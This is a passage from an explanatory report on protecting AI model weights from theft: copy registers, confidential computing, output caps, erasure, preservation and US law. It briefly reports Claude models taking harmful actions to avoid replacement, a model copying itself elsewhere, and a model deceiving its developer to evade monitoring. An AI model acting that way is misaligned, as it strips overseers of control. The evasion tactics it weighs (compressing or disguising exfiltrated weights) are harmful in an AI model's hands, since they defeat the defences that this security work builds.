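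Chip accounts are therefore much better at detecting the secret training of a large model than the use of a stolen one. They could still show who can run a stolen model on a large scale. They won't help if the thief is a state with plenty of legitimate chips, because one more model among its normal work would be hard to notice.

### Bytes crossing a boundary

Someone who steals weights over a network has to send a lot of data out. Network equipment can count the outgoing bytes exactly, but it is harder to tell what they contain. The company can compare the total with the outgoing traffic its recorded work should have produced.

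This works better when there is less legitimate traffic. Suppose a public service sends a billion answers a day at 4 kilobytes each, for a total of 4 terabytes. If the company can't explain 1% of that traffic, a thief could hide 40 gigabytes a day in the gap and take all of K3's 1.56 terabytes in 39 days. The reprocessing plant has the same problem, because a small error in measuring a large flow can hide a serious loss. If a weight enclave sends out only 10 gigabytes of logs and test results a day, a 1% gap is 100 megabytes a day, and the same theft would take about 43 years.

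Weights should be kept in places that send out little data, because copying them out would take longer. A thief could shorten that time by compressing the model further and accepting worse performance. They might also disguise the weights as ordinary answers, so that every byte appeared to have an explanation. Counting outgoing bytes also misses weights that someone carries out on a drive. Counting only detects theft, so preventing it requires an output cap enforced by hardware.

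### A register of copies

These counts are more useful if they refer to the same list of copies. A register could have an entry for each copy, like this one for a hypothetical model:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Copy number | 0412 |
| Contents | Finished model, version 3, complete, four-bit, 1.56 terabytes |
| Hash | One for the encrypted file, one for the decrypted weights |
| Made from | Copy 0398 |
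| Location | Site B, enclave 2, drive serial number 77105 |
| Custodian | A named employee and a deputy |
| Key holder | Key hardware at site A, which needs two of three named people |
| Purpose | Testing before delivery to a defence ministry |
| Approved by | Two names, with the date |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, then renewal or witnessed destruction |
| Last check | Date, result and the checker's name |

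A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. If even one bit of the file changes, the hash will almost certainly change too, so a matching hash shows that the copy is intact and is the one in the register. Checking a file the size of K3's takes 13 minutes at a reading speed of 2 gigabytes per second. The entry needs two hashes because the same weights produce a different encrypted file under each key.

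Copies that are answering requests are harder to register, because they are spread across many chips and may exist for only a few hours. US rules for some less sensitive uranium exempt small items and those that exist for less than 14 days. A similar exemption for running copies would be risky, because a thief could steal the weights in far less than 14 days. It would be better for the software that starts each copy to register it automatically and close the entry when the copy stops.

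The people who run the models should not control the register, just as nuclear accountants must be independent of production. Both the sender and the recipient should record each transfer. When an American plant ships nuclear material, it must report the transfer by the end of the next working day, and the recipient files a separate report within ten days. For weights, both reports could be automatic, and a transfer that only one side reported should raise an alarm within minutes. For the Los Alamos copy, such a register would also show details such as who signed for the drive and what happened to it afterwards.

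A complete register would also be valuable to a thief, since it would show where every copy is and whom to bribe, so most staff should see only the entries they need. Hosting companies and their suppliers would have to register their copies too, or the register would not track copies past the first contractor. In the Fireworks case, the register would have had to include the outside cloud provider.

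### Copies that don't match

A search for known hashes will miss fine-tuned and compressed versions. If users fill in the "made from" field honestly, the company can still trace all the versions that descend from a model it wants to withdraw.

To identify unregistered versions, the company can compare their weights with the original's. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, and compression mostly rounds it, so a program can often recognise the original. A thief can defeat this comparison by encrypting the copy, which makes it look like random data, so the company then has to account for disk space instead. The registered files and free space on a drive in the enclave should add up to the drive's capacity, and an unexplained terabyte deserves investigation whatever it appears to contain.

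Partial copies need a running total, because sixteen exports of 100 gigabytes are enough for a complete copy of K3, even if each looks harmless. The IAEA adds up unexplained differences over several periods, partly because a thief may take material in small amounts. A company could similarly add up exports for each person and project. It should act before the total reaches 100%, because a thief might be able to repair a model with a few missing pieces by retraining it.

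Some small files matter more than their size suggests. Engineers often store a fine-tuned version of a model as a separate file of changes, which may be less than 1% of the model's size. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so if an intelligence agency fine-tunes it on secret documents, the file of changes is the part that needs protecting.

The company also has to decide when a descendant can leave the register. The IAEA can stop tracking nuclear material once it determines that the material has been used up, is too diluted to use or is practically impossible to recover. A version of the weights could stay on the register until someone outside the team that made it has shown that the sensitive abilities are gone and that retraining would not easily restore them. A distilled model with the same dangerous abilities needs its own entry, even if it contains none of the original weights.

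## How can weights be used without being copied?

Registers and seals can show that somebody reached the weights, but by then that person may already have copied them. It would be better to run the model so that nobody can copy the weights. Ordinary encryption can't do this, even with a split key, because a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply by them. Some cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted, but they are far too slow for a model with trillions of weights.

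The practical remedies hide the decrypted weights inside the chip, restrict which programs can touch them, or limit how much data can leave.

### A protected run, step by step

Confidential computing shields data from the host while a chip is processing it. The host is everything else in the server, including the main processor, the operating system and the administrators who control them. Suppose a company runs its model on machines rented from a cloud operator it doesn't fully trust. Under the conditions that RAND and Thiergart and colleagues set, a run would go roughly like this:

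1. The host copies the encrypted weights from a disk to the accelerator, the chip that runs the model. The host sees only scrambled data. The company has to trust the cipher and whoever created the key.
2. When the accelerator starts up, it calculates a hash of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. It signs the hash with a secret that the manufacturer embedded in the chip. This is attestation. The company's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved ones. The company has to trust that the manufacturer kept no copy of the secret and that nobody has extracted it from the chip.
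3. If everything matches, the key server sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can open. The company has to trust the people who can edit the approved list, since they could add software that leaks.
4. The accelerator blocks the host from its memory, decrypts the weights and runs the model. If the model needs many accelerators, they check one another's identity and encrypt the data that passes between them. The company has to trust that the chip's barriers hold.
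5. The program returns the model's answer and nothing else, and the accelerator encrypts the answer before it lets the host back in. The company has to trust the reviewers who examined the program.

RAND would have the chip generate the key itself and never release it, so no key server could leak it. The company would then presumably have to encrypt the weights separately for each chip or group of chips.

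Attestation shows which code a chip is running, but not whether the code is harmless. RAND points out that someone can copy a whole model by repeatedly running a seemingly harmless program that returns one weight per request. Copying Kimi K3 this way would take about a month at a million requests per second. RAND therefore wants the chip to run only code that auditors have approved in advance and that can output nothing except the model's response.

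Current hardware does not fully support this sequence. In 2024 RAND found that confidential computing on AI chips did not protect against physical attacks, and in March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues reported that commercial products still excluded such attacks from their protections. This matters in a rented data centre, where the operator's technicians can open the server. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also rely partly on the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights on the accelerator.

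Current chips also don't stop someone from combining harmless operations into a harmful sequence, which careful reviewers also fail to catch. Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible remedies. The chip's firmware could run operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the need to trust the main processor. Alternatively, the company could merge the many small programs in a run into a few large ones and verify that no combination of them leaks data. This wouldn't require a chip maker's help, but the engineering would be more complicated.

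Confidential computing could let a government agency hold a model without being able to read its weights. The agency's server administrators could start and stop the vendor's model but not open the file. If the attestation included a hash of the weights, the agency could also confirm that it was running the version it had tested. This would have addressed the Pentagon's early fear that Anthropic might alter Claude during an operation, but not its later fear about behaviour trained in before delivery. On an isolated network like the one at Los Alamos, the key server would also have to be inside the network, and whoever ran it would decide whether the model could start.

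### The weight enclave

Most people at an AI company need only a model's answers, but researchers who study or retrain the model need more. RAND proposes three kinds of access for them at SL3. They can use functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that runs the model on their inputs and another that passes corrections back through it for fine-tuning. They can run any code on a machine with a tight limit on its output. They can also work freely in a guarded room where the computers have no outside connections. RAND would limit the output-limited access to 100 people, the isolated room to 50, and permission to copy the weights to 20. Many popular research tools would have to change because they read the weights directly.

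The weight enclave that Thiergart and colleagues propose is stricter, since it allows only signed code and no interactive programming. Training, fine-tuning, answering requests and studying the model's inner workings happen inside the enclave, and other work happens on the wider SL5 network. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to write and run their own research experiments. Their draft puts these on confined machines outside the enclave, to keep code without a full human review away from the weights. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, so the enclave would be a large change for some companies.

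Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. A company that wants to move more data out of an enclave than the output cap allows must physically carry it on encrypted drives. RAND's version of SL5 is stricter, allowing data to leave the isolated network only on media with at most a hundredth of the capacity needed for the full weights, and no more than 50 GB to leave per month in total. For a model the size of K3, the media limit would allow a DVD but not a Blu-ray disc.

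These limits would make it much slower to train one model across several sites. In the usual method, each site works on different data, calculates a correction for every weight and averages its corrections with those from the other sites. At sixteen bits per correction, one exchange for K3 is 5.6 terabytes. A large training run may need hundreds of thousands of exchanges, and each would take 65 days over a link capped at 1 MB per second.

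Compressing the corrections would make the exchange faster, but a thief could compress the weights too. Scher and Thiergart point out that a ten-hour exchange may be enough to discourage distributed training, but weights that a thief can steal in ten hours are not secure. A cap tight enough to protect the weights will therefore also rule out ordinary training over the network.

Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange corrections once a day on physical drives during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. With only 365 exchanges a year, researchers would need a very different training method. The drives would also be large enough to hold the whole model, so somebody would have to check that they contained corrections and not weights. A company could avoid these exchanges by training in one very large building, if it could get enough electricity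 there.

### A sealed box for a whole model

Organisations that certify websites' identities rely on hardware security modules, sealed devices that use a secret key without ever revealing it. RAND proposes a similar module for entire models, with the weights existing only inside it. The module could answer requests and do limited fine-tuning, but it could not export the weights. The hardware would enforce this restriction, so even signed software could not override it, and a tamper-proof casing would protect against anyone with physical access. RAND considers this design far more robust than its other suggestions, partly because it leaves little to attack or misconfigure.

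In 2024 RAND knew of no working example of a tamper-proof weight module. An ordinary module stores a few keys, but one for K3 would have to enclose at least a server with eight accelerators, and probably 64 or more accelerators to run efficiently. It would be difficult to cool, and a broken chip would be difficult to replace without breaking the seal. RAND also lists as unsolved how modules would share weights during training, how they would perhaps copy them to new modules when demand rises, and how designers would stop users from reconstructing the weights through repeated fine-tuning. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a tamper-proof weight module eighth in importance among AI security priorities and confidential computing fourth.

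A working module would also make nuclear-style accounting possible again. If the weights can't leave the module, inspectors could count modules and check their serial numbers and seals, and a missing module would mean a missing copy. A vendor could lend a module to a ministry and take it back when the contract ended. With an ordinary file, the vendor could never be sure that the ministry hadn't kept a copy.

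### How long would it take to carry the weights out?

A cap on the data leaving a data centre is useful even if a thief has defeated every other defence. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, explain that if only 10 GB leaves, nobody can steal more than 10 GB, whatever method they use. Hardware can enforce the cap, for example through a cable that carries only so much data, so it works even if nobody notices the theft. Scher and Thiergart attribute a version of this idea to Greenblatt, who proposed upload limits in 2024. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing data. The paper also recommends that a server send a message only in reply to an incoming request, so that nothing inside can start a transfer.

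The time needed to steal a weight file is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave. At 1 MB per second, a 2 TB file would take about 23 days. A popular public service has to send data much faster. If it produces 10 million tokens (short pieces of text) per second at 4 bytes each, it sends 40 MB per second, and the same file could leave in about 14 hours. In this worst case, the thief uses the whole connection and no customer gets an answer. A thief who used only 1% of the traffic would need 58 days.

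Compression shortens these times. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, report that attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of ability, though they tested models far smaller than K3. These factors apply to weights at sixteen bits each. A file that already uses four bits per weight could shrink only a quarter as much. For a 2 TB file at sixteen bits, the times are:

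| Output cap | What it corresponds to | Full file | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 KB per second | 5% of the file per year | 20 years | 15 months | 73 days |
| 1 MB per second | A moderate cap | 23 days | 35 hours | 6 hours |
| 40 MB per second | A large public service | 14 hours | 52 minutes | 8 minutes |

The cap of 5% a year is RAND's example for SL4. At 4 bytes per token, it allows about 800 tokens per second, enough to serve perhaps 16 people at a time. The cap has to cover all of a company's sites together. If each of the 156 copies in the earlier example had its own 5% allowance, a thief with access to all of them could assemble a complete copy in about seven weeks.

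RAND partly accounted for compression. It advised companies to assume that a thief needs only four bits per weight, and that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. It also recommended treating a model's effective size as at least ten times smaller than its file. By that standard, an annual cap of 5% of the file would let out half of the effective model. One of RAND's examples for SL3 looks too generous. If 50 researchers could each take out 1 GB a month, they could remove 600 GB a year. That is 30% of a 2 TB file, although RAND gives 1% a year as an example of a suitable limit.

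### Making the answers smaller

Defenders can use compression too. A language model can guess most of a text, so the sender has to transmit only what the model would get wrong. In tests on chatbot conversations, Rinberg and colleagues reduced text to about a tenth of the space its tokens normally take, or roughly 0.2 bytes per token. The public service could then lower its cap from 40 to 2 MB per second, and stealing an uncompressed 2 TB file would take 12 days instead of 14 hours. If the thief compressed the weights to a sixteenth of their size, however, the theft would take 17 hours. The method also requires the computers on both sides of the boundary to make exactly the same predictions, and small differences between chips can garble the text.

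Rinberg and colleagues also tested a stricter design, in which the strongest model sits behind a very tight cap on outgoing data and can send only yes or no. A weaker model outside drafts an answer, generates ten questions about it, such as whether a particular step is correct, and revises the draft using the replies. Only ten bits have to leave, because the strong model can work out the questions by simulating the weak one. At a billion revised answers a day, 1.25 GB would leave daily, so a 2 TB file would take more than four years to leave.

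Rinberg's team used two of Anthropic's Claude models, Haiku as the weak one and Opus as the strong one. With ten answers from Opus, Haiku solved 23% to 72% of the problems that only Opus could otherwise solve on the easier tests, and 7% to 38% on the harder ones.

Much of this improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. When Haiku answered its own questions, it solved 19% of such problems on a test of school mathematics, compared with 23% when Opus answered. In programming, the figures were 36% and 38%. Opus also had the correct solutions in these tests, which it would not have in normal use, so it may help less in practice. The design might suit problems with a definite answer, but Rinberg and colleagues did not test it on open-ended work such as writing or giving advice.

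### Who is right about caps?

Some of RAND's experts considered output caps an extremely useful way to prevent theft without hindering legitimate work. Others said caps did not work and would severely harm legitimate use.

Supporters and sceptics of caps may have been thinking of different systems. The supporters have the better case for internal research, because a company can process most of the output inside the enclave and send out less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting the model's reasoning and keeping only its conclusions, or combining many results into one. The strongest model could also send out only the plan of an experiment for weaker models outside to carry out. The sceptics have the better case for a service with millions of customers, because the company can't condense the answers people pay for and has to raise the cap whenever the service grows or adds voice or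 video.

Internal use can also produce a lot of data. If 10,000 AI agents each write 50 tokens per second, they produce 2 MB per second in total, twice the moderate cap in the table. Most of that text would have to stay inside the enclave.

Caps work only if the weights are much larger than the output that legitimately needs to leave. The SL5 draft states this assumption and calls for other controls where it doesn't hold. RAND warns that caps may become unworkable if much smaller models gain dangerous abilities. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep its models answering requests at SL5 at all.

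### Copying a model's abilities

A model's answers have to leave the building, and a rival can train its own model on them, which is called distillation. If the rival wanted 10 billion tokens of answers, at 4 bytes each, they would take up 40 GB, or 2% of the size of a 2 TB weight file. Under a cap of 1 MB per second, the weights would take 23 days to send out, but these answers would take only 11 hours. The large public service sends that much text every 17 minutes. The rival can open ordinary accounts and pay for the answers, without breaking in. Controls on the weights file can't prevent this kind of loss, which the three US agencies warned about in September 2026.

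A company can try to recognise distillation from the pattern of requests. RAND recommends looking for unusual numbers and types of questions and blocking suspicious accounts. The company has to add up requests over time and across all its users, because a rival can spread them over many sessions and false identities. At SL4, the company would also make small random changes to the model's outputs. RAND considers these measures less reliable than most of its other recommendations because the field is young. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that someone with access to a model could use their methods to extract more proprietary information from each bit it sends.

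Distillation is much less of a threat to a government model used by a few hundred cleared analysts than to a commercial chatbot. The SL5 draft lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect, and on an isolated network only approved staff can collect them. But if the government's model is a modified copy of a commercial one, a rival can still distil most of its general abilities from the public service.

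### Protecting the know-how

A rival that learns how a company builds its models may not need to steal their weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study published in July, examines how companies could protect the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. It identifies 44 ways to steal these insights, in nine categories, compared with the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND listed in 2024. The insights are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, so a company can't lock them in an enclave the way it can lock up a file. A spy might learn one from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

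Thiergart says that such a secret can be a couple of lines of code and considers it much harder to protect than weights. The talk mentions an engineer who took more than 500 chip design documents from Google. If each was 1 MB, they would pass through a cap of 1 MB per second in about eight minutes.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels, each matched to a grade of attacker, like the levels for weights. They mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which means letting people see only the parts of the research they need. The two lowest levels mostly extend ordinary corporate security. The third adds a formal classification system and controls on insiders. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. Some of these measures would take years to prepare.

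Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, and compartmentalisation makes that harder. Thiergart argues that the extreme version common in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much at AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the higher levels would substantially restrict normal research, and they leave each company to decide which insights justify those restrictions. A sensible company would probably reserve the strictest rules for the few methods that rivals are unlikely to discover soon. Some of the researchers who know those methods will still change jobs and take that knowledge with them.

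## Can weights be destroyed, and can destruction be proved?

A company can try to destroy model files it no longer wants, though it can't take back what its former researchers know. When it reports that it has destroyed a model, it could be making any of three claims, which need very different evidence: that a particular drive no longer holds the weights, that the company has no copy left, or that no copy exists anywhere.

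| Claim | Evidence that can support it | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| This device no longer holds the weights | Watching the device melt, erasing its key, or proof that other data fills its memory | Memory that nobody checked, or a spare copy of the key |
| This organisation has no copy | A complete register, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers | One forgotten backup or one dishonest employee |
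| No copy exists anywhere | Very little, unless the weights never left sealed hardware | One thief, customer or contractor with the file |

A company can't prove that no copy of a model's weights exists, because nobody can search every drive in the world. It can only show where the weights could have gone. If anyone can download the weights, as with Kimi K3, the company has no way to support that claim from the day of release.

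### Erasing a drive

Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the drive's index, and the data stays until something overwrites it. The current American guide to proper erasure is Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), which NIST released in September to replace a 2014 edition. Its July draft sorts the methods into three grades. Clearing a drive replaces the data at every address the user can reach, which stops someone with ordinary software from recovering it. Purging a drive makes recovery infeasible even for the best laboratories but may leave the drive usable. Destroying a drive gives the same protection but makes it unusable.

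Overwriting works better on magnetic disks than on flash drives. Flash drives move data around to spread the wear, and they have spare memory that the user can't address. In Chandramouli and Hibbard's example, a drive with 1,024 GB of memory offers its user only 900 GB. Overwriting all 900 GB could leave 124 GB of old data, or 8% of a file the size of K3's. Storage systems spread large files over many drives, so in the worst case 13 drives cleared this way could together hold a whole copy. Organisations used to overwrite disks up to 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because it achieves very little.

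To purge a flash drive, the owner can use its built-in sanitise command, which is better at reaching the spare memory, but must trust that the manufacturer built the command properly. Demagnetising works on some magnetic disks but not on flash, and existing demagnetisers may be too weak for newer disks.

Whether physical destruction works also depends on the method. Chandramouli and Hibbard would shred or pulverise only the least sensitive drives, because modern drives pack so much data into a small space. A one-terabyte memory card measures 15 by 11 mm. Cutting it into 2 mm squares makes about 41 pieces, which hold an average of 24 GB each. Reading a broken piece of a memory chip would be extremely difficult, but a state might try it if the model were valuable enough. Melting or burning the card avoids this problem.

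A company that rents cloud storage can't do any of this, because it doesn't know which drives hold its data and other customers may be using the same drives. Chandramouli and Hibbard say that cryptographic erasure may be its only option. Their guide doesn't bind national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve it, so a classified copy like the one at Los Alamos may fall under other rules.

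### Erasing the key

Cryptographic erasure destroys the key and leaves the scrambled data where it is. For a hypothetical company with 40 stored copies of a model, it could work like this:

1. Before writing any weights to disk, the company encrypts them with a random 256-bit data key.
2. It encrypts the data key with a master key, which stays inside tamper-resistant hardware. Each stored copy includes the encrypted data key.
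3. When a job needs the weights, the hardware decrypts the data key and sends it to an approved chip.
4. To destroy the model, two custodians order the hardware to overwrite the master key. Nobody can then recover the data key, so nobody can read the 40 copies.

The last step takes a fraction of a second, whereas overwriting one K3-sized file at 2 GB per second takes 13 minutes. Guessing the data key is hopeless because there are about 10⁷⁷ possibilities, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years. Cryptographic erasure also works on copies the company has lost, such as a stolen backup drive, provided the thief never had a key.

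The method fails if a key or an unencrypted copy survives. Suppose an administrator backed up the master key to a memory stick and forgot about it. Anyone who finds the stick can recover the data key and open any of the 40 copies. Destroying the master key also doesn't help if a crashed server wrote its memory, including the data key, to disk. If an engineer saved the decrypted weights to a workstation while debugging, anyone who obtains that copy can use it without a key.

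Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore advise against relying on cryptographic erasure when the keys have been backed up, unless the organisation is highly confident about how and where it stored them. They also rule it out for a drive that held sensitive data before encryption was turned on, unless someone erased that data first. According to NIST (2025), the final guide clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable.

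A model is much easier to destroy if the company never copied it widely, because small chances of a mistake add up across copies. If each of the 163 copies in the earlier accounting example had an independent 1% chance of leaving decrypted data behind somewhere, the chance of at least one such leftover would be 81%. With five copies, it would be about 5%.

Even the device may report success when erasure is incomplete. Chandramouli and Hibbard include a sample statement that a drive manufacturer might publish. The hypothetical drive tries to rewrite a key stored in a defective spot, but reports success even if that fails, as long as the rest of the operation worked. A buyer who read the statement would know to melt that drive as well.

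### Keys that nobody can recover

At SL5, RAND wants keys that nobody can recover. If a key has never had a backup, a company that erases it can make a much stronger claim to have destroyed the weights, because there is no forgotten copy to worry about. But a hardware fault could also destroy the weights by accident.

A company could reduce that risk by keeping three copies, each encrypted under a different key stored in separate hardware. If each device had a 2% chance of failing in a year, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing all three would be 8 in a million. Destroying the model would then mean erasing three keys. The company could also reduce the risk by splitting a key into shares. With Shamir's 2-of-3 scheme, destroying any two shares destroys the key, provided no machine kept a complete copy of it.

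Some hardware erases its own keys when it detects tampering, such as someone drilling into the casing. Engineers call this zeroization, and it can be as simple as overwriting the key with zeros. It protects a stolen module even when no custodian is there to order the erasure. Scher and Thiergart describe an enclosure for AI chips that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They think engineers could design and test one version of the wider system in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The sensor would have to be sensitive enough to detect a careful attacker, but not so sensitive that it destroys working equipment.

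COMSEC's signed destruction records are good evidence that a key card is gone, but the Walker case showed that someone could have copied it first. For weights, witnesses should also check what they are destroying, because a company could substitute a drive full of random numbers. An attesting chip could decrypt the weights and calculate their hash, which the witnesses could compare with the hash in the register without seeing the weights.

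### Proofs of secure erasure

A proof of secure erasure lets an outside checker confirm that a device has erased its memory, without destroying the device. Most such proofs fill the memory with meaningless data, according to *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019). The paper adopts a definition by the computer scientists Perito and Tsudik, under which erasure is secure if, at some point in every successful run, the device's memory holds the same data as the checker's, and that data is as large as the device's entire writable memory.

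In the simplest version, the checker sends enough random data to fill the device's memory and asks the device to send it all back. Suppose a device with 1 TB of memory secretly keeps 10 GB of weights. Because random data can't be compressed, the device has room for only 990 GB of the checker's data and would have to guess the other 10 GB, or 80 billion bits. A server with 30 TB of storage would need almost seven hours to receive the data at 10 gigabits per second, and just as long to send it back.

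Other designs trade thoroughness against speed. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several, including DFKP and KK. DFKP erases the full memory and has a formal security proof. KK needs less computation but erases only a small fraction of the memory, so it would be useless for showing that a server no longer holds a model.

A dishonest device can avoid erasing anything if it can send the checker's data to a helper machine and fetch it back when asked. Earlier designs therefore required the device to be isolated during the test. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, developed three protocols that require only that the link between the device and its helper be relatively slow.

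Timing can expose the helper. The checker can fill the memory with random blocks, then request 500 of them at random and time each reply. A device that has kept 1% of its memory for weights is missing 1% of the blocks, and fetching one from the helper would take too long. The chance that none of the 500 requests is for a missing block is only 0.7%. If the device has kept just 0.1%, that chance rises to 61%, so detecting small leftovers takes many more requests.

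Even a perfect proof of secure erasure covers only the memory tested. It can't account for a drive that someone unplugged beforehand, or for memory the checker doesn't know about, such as a flash drive's spare cells. These proofs would be most useful for a server whose parts an inspector has already counted, for example before the server goes back to a cloud operator.

### Lessons from dismantling warheads

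Arms control experts have worked on a similar problem, which is how to let inspectors confirm that a country has taken apart a real warhead without teaching them how to build one. In a typical plan, the inspectors first measure the object's radiation with a device that shows only whether the reading matches a warhead's. They tag and seal the object's container, then follow it to the dismantlement building. They check that the room is empty, watch every exit while the technicians work out of sight, and seal the containers that come out. Britain and Norway rehearsed parts of this in 2009 with a mock weapon that contained radioactive cobalt. The Norwegians played the country that owned it, and the British played the inspectors.

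Inspectors could follow a drive from the server rack to the furnace much as they would follow a warhead through dismantlement, with a hash check in place of the radiation reading. This would give them good evidence that the drive is gone, but it wouldn't show whether other copies of the weights exist. The warhead procedure has a similar limit, because watching one warhead being dismantled doesn't reveal how many others the country has hidden.

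Continuous observation is more useful for warheads than for weights, because a warhead's owner can't easily have duplicated it before the inspectors arrived. Weights could have been copied before they were sealed, so their earlier history matters most. An unbroken chain of custody would have to start in training and cover every snapshot, which would be practical only if the weights had never existed outside an enclave or a sealed module. No company could show this for its existing models.

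Evidence about the whole organisation has to come from several places. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend recording each drive when it enters the organisation, when it leaves its last place of use and when it arrives for erasure. Without the earlier records, erasure certificates show only that someone erased the drives they list.

Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. These methods probably work best when many people know the secret. If 20 people know about a hidden copy and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 64%. If only two know, the chance is about 10%, and an administrator who keeps a copy on a drive without telling anyone might never be found.

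### Training the model again

Destroying every copy of the weights doesn't prevent someone from recreating the model's abilities. Anyone who kept the training data, the code and enough computing power can train a new model. Its weights would be different because training starts from random numbers, but its abilities would probably be similar. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, which many companies and most states could afford, and improved methods usually make repeating the training cheaper. Someone who kept a large set of the model's answers could also recover part of its abilities by distillation.

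A company that destroys weights to remove a dangerous ability therefore also has to decide what to do with the recipe. Destroying an intelligence agency's fine-tuned version of K3 achieves little if the secret documents and the training script remain on a contractor's server, since someone could repeat the fine-tuning. Destroying the recipe of a general-purpose model would be much harder, because the company uses most of the same code and data to build the next model.

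### Reasons to keep the weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models deployed for significant internal use from then on. Anthropic gives four reasons. Some users value particular models, and researchers want to study old ones. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid being replaced, and Anthropic hopes that preserving weights will make such actions less likely. More speculatively, it thinks models might have interests that matter morally.

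Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) restated the promise in January with an exception for extreme cases, "such as if we were legally required to delete these weights". It covers models that Anthropic has "deployed or used significantly internally", which seems to include Claude Gov, a model the public can't use. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 that month but, beyond storing its weights, still lets paying users talk to it, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

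Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, accepts much of this but imagines that Anthropic discovers, some time after release, that a model can help build biological weapons. Keeping the weights might be unacceptably reckless, because someone could steal them or the model could copy itself elsewhere. Haggstrom also rejects preserving models as a way to keep them from misbehaving, arguing that a company that has to worry about angering its model should never have deployed it. This is a good argument about deployment, but it offers less guidance to a company that has already deployed such a model and can store the file cheaply. Haggstrom's objection about theft is more serious. Anthropic's exception for extreme cases may leave room for it, though the only example Anthropic gives is a legal duty.

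The promise also depends on the company's survival. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if Anthropic closes. Anthropic has since said it will try to preserve the weights. A new custodian would need security as good as Anthropic's, and bankruptcy would be a bad time to look for one.

The law can also require a company or agency to keep a model. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant evidence, which might include the exact version of a model that caused harm. American agencies may destroy federal records only under procedures set by law, so Chandramouli and Hibbard tell them to consult their records officers before erasing anything. It is unclear whether weights count as records, so an agency should settle that before it destroys them.

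Investigators also need the weights so that they can repeat an incident, change one detail and see whether the model acts differently. Logs only show what it did. If the Pentagon suspected that a vendor had trained harmful behaviour into a model, destroying that version would eliminate the best evidence. Restoring a clean older copy is also the quickest way to recover after an intruder deletes or alters the current one.

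### Sealed storage

Most of these reasons justify keeping only one or two copies, which almost nobody should be able to use. A reader of Haggstrom's article suggested storing a dangerous model offline in a maximum-security facility, letting researchers study it there for a while, and setting a date for its deletion. The company could encrypt the weights and divide the key among five people in different organisations, so that any three of them together could decrypt the file. It could keep the drive in a sealed vault with no network connection and record every opening. If nobody justified an extension by the deletion date, the key holders would destroy their shares of the key.

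Sealed storage also makes it easier to destroy the other copies. A researcher who knows the model will survive has less reason to keep a private copy, and lawyers have less reason to block the destruction of the rest. Anthropic could keep its promise with two or three well-guarded copies of each model and erase all the others.

The risk of theft accumulates for as long as a copy of the weights exists. If a vault has a 0.5% chance of having its weights stolen in any year, the chance over 20 years is almost 10%. This hardly matters for an ordinary retired model, because public models will probably have overtaken it long before then. A model with a rare and dangerous skill could stay worth stealing for much longer. Its custodians should set an early deletion date and extend it only for a specific reason, such as an unfinished investigation or a court order.

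## Who should set the rules and check them?

Sealed vaults, split keys and registers of copies cost money and slow people down. As of December 2026, American law leaves AI companies to decide which of these precautions to take and, for the most part, to judge whether they work.

### What the law requires now

The main American statute in force is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

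This clause covers theft and tampering by both insiders and hackers, but it sets no minimum standard for security. A company could comply by describing mediocre security and maintaining it. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether a company has complied, because it may redact the published framework to protect its security, though it must keep the full text for five years.

The reporting rule is weaker. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but a theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the company probably wouldn't have to report it. An American nuclear plant has one hour to report a theft of plutonium, whether or not anyone is hurt. California's rule is stricter when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.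 If the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, the developer must report it even without an injury.

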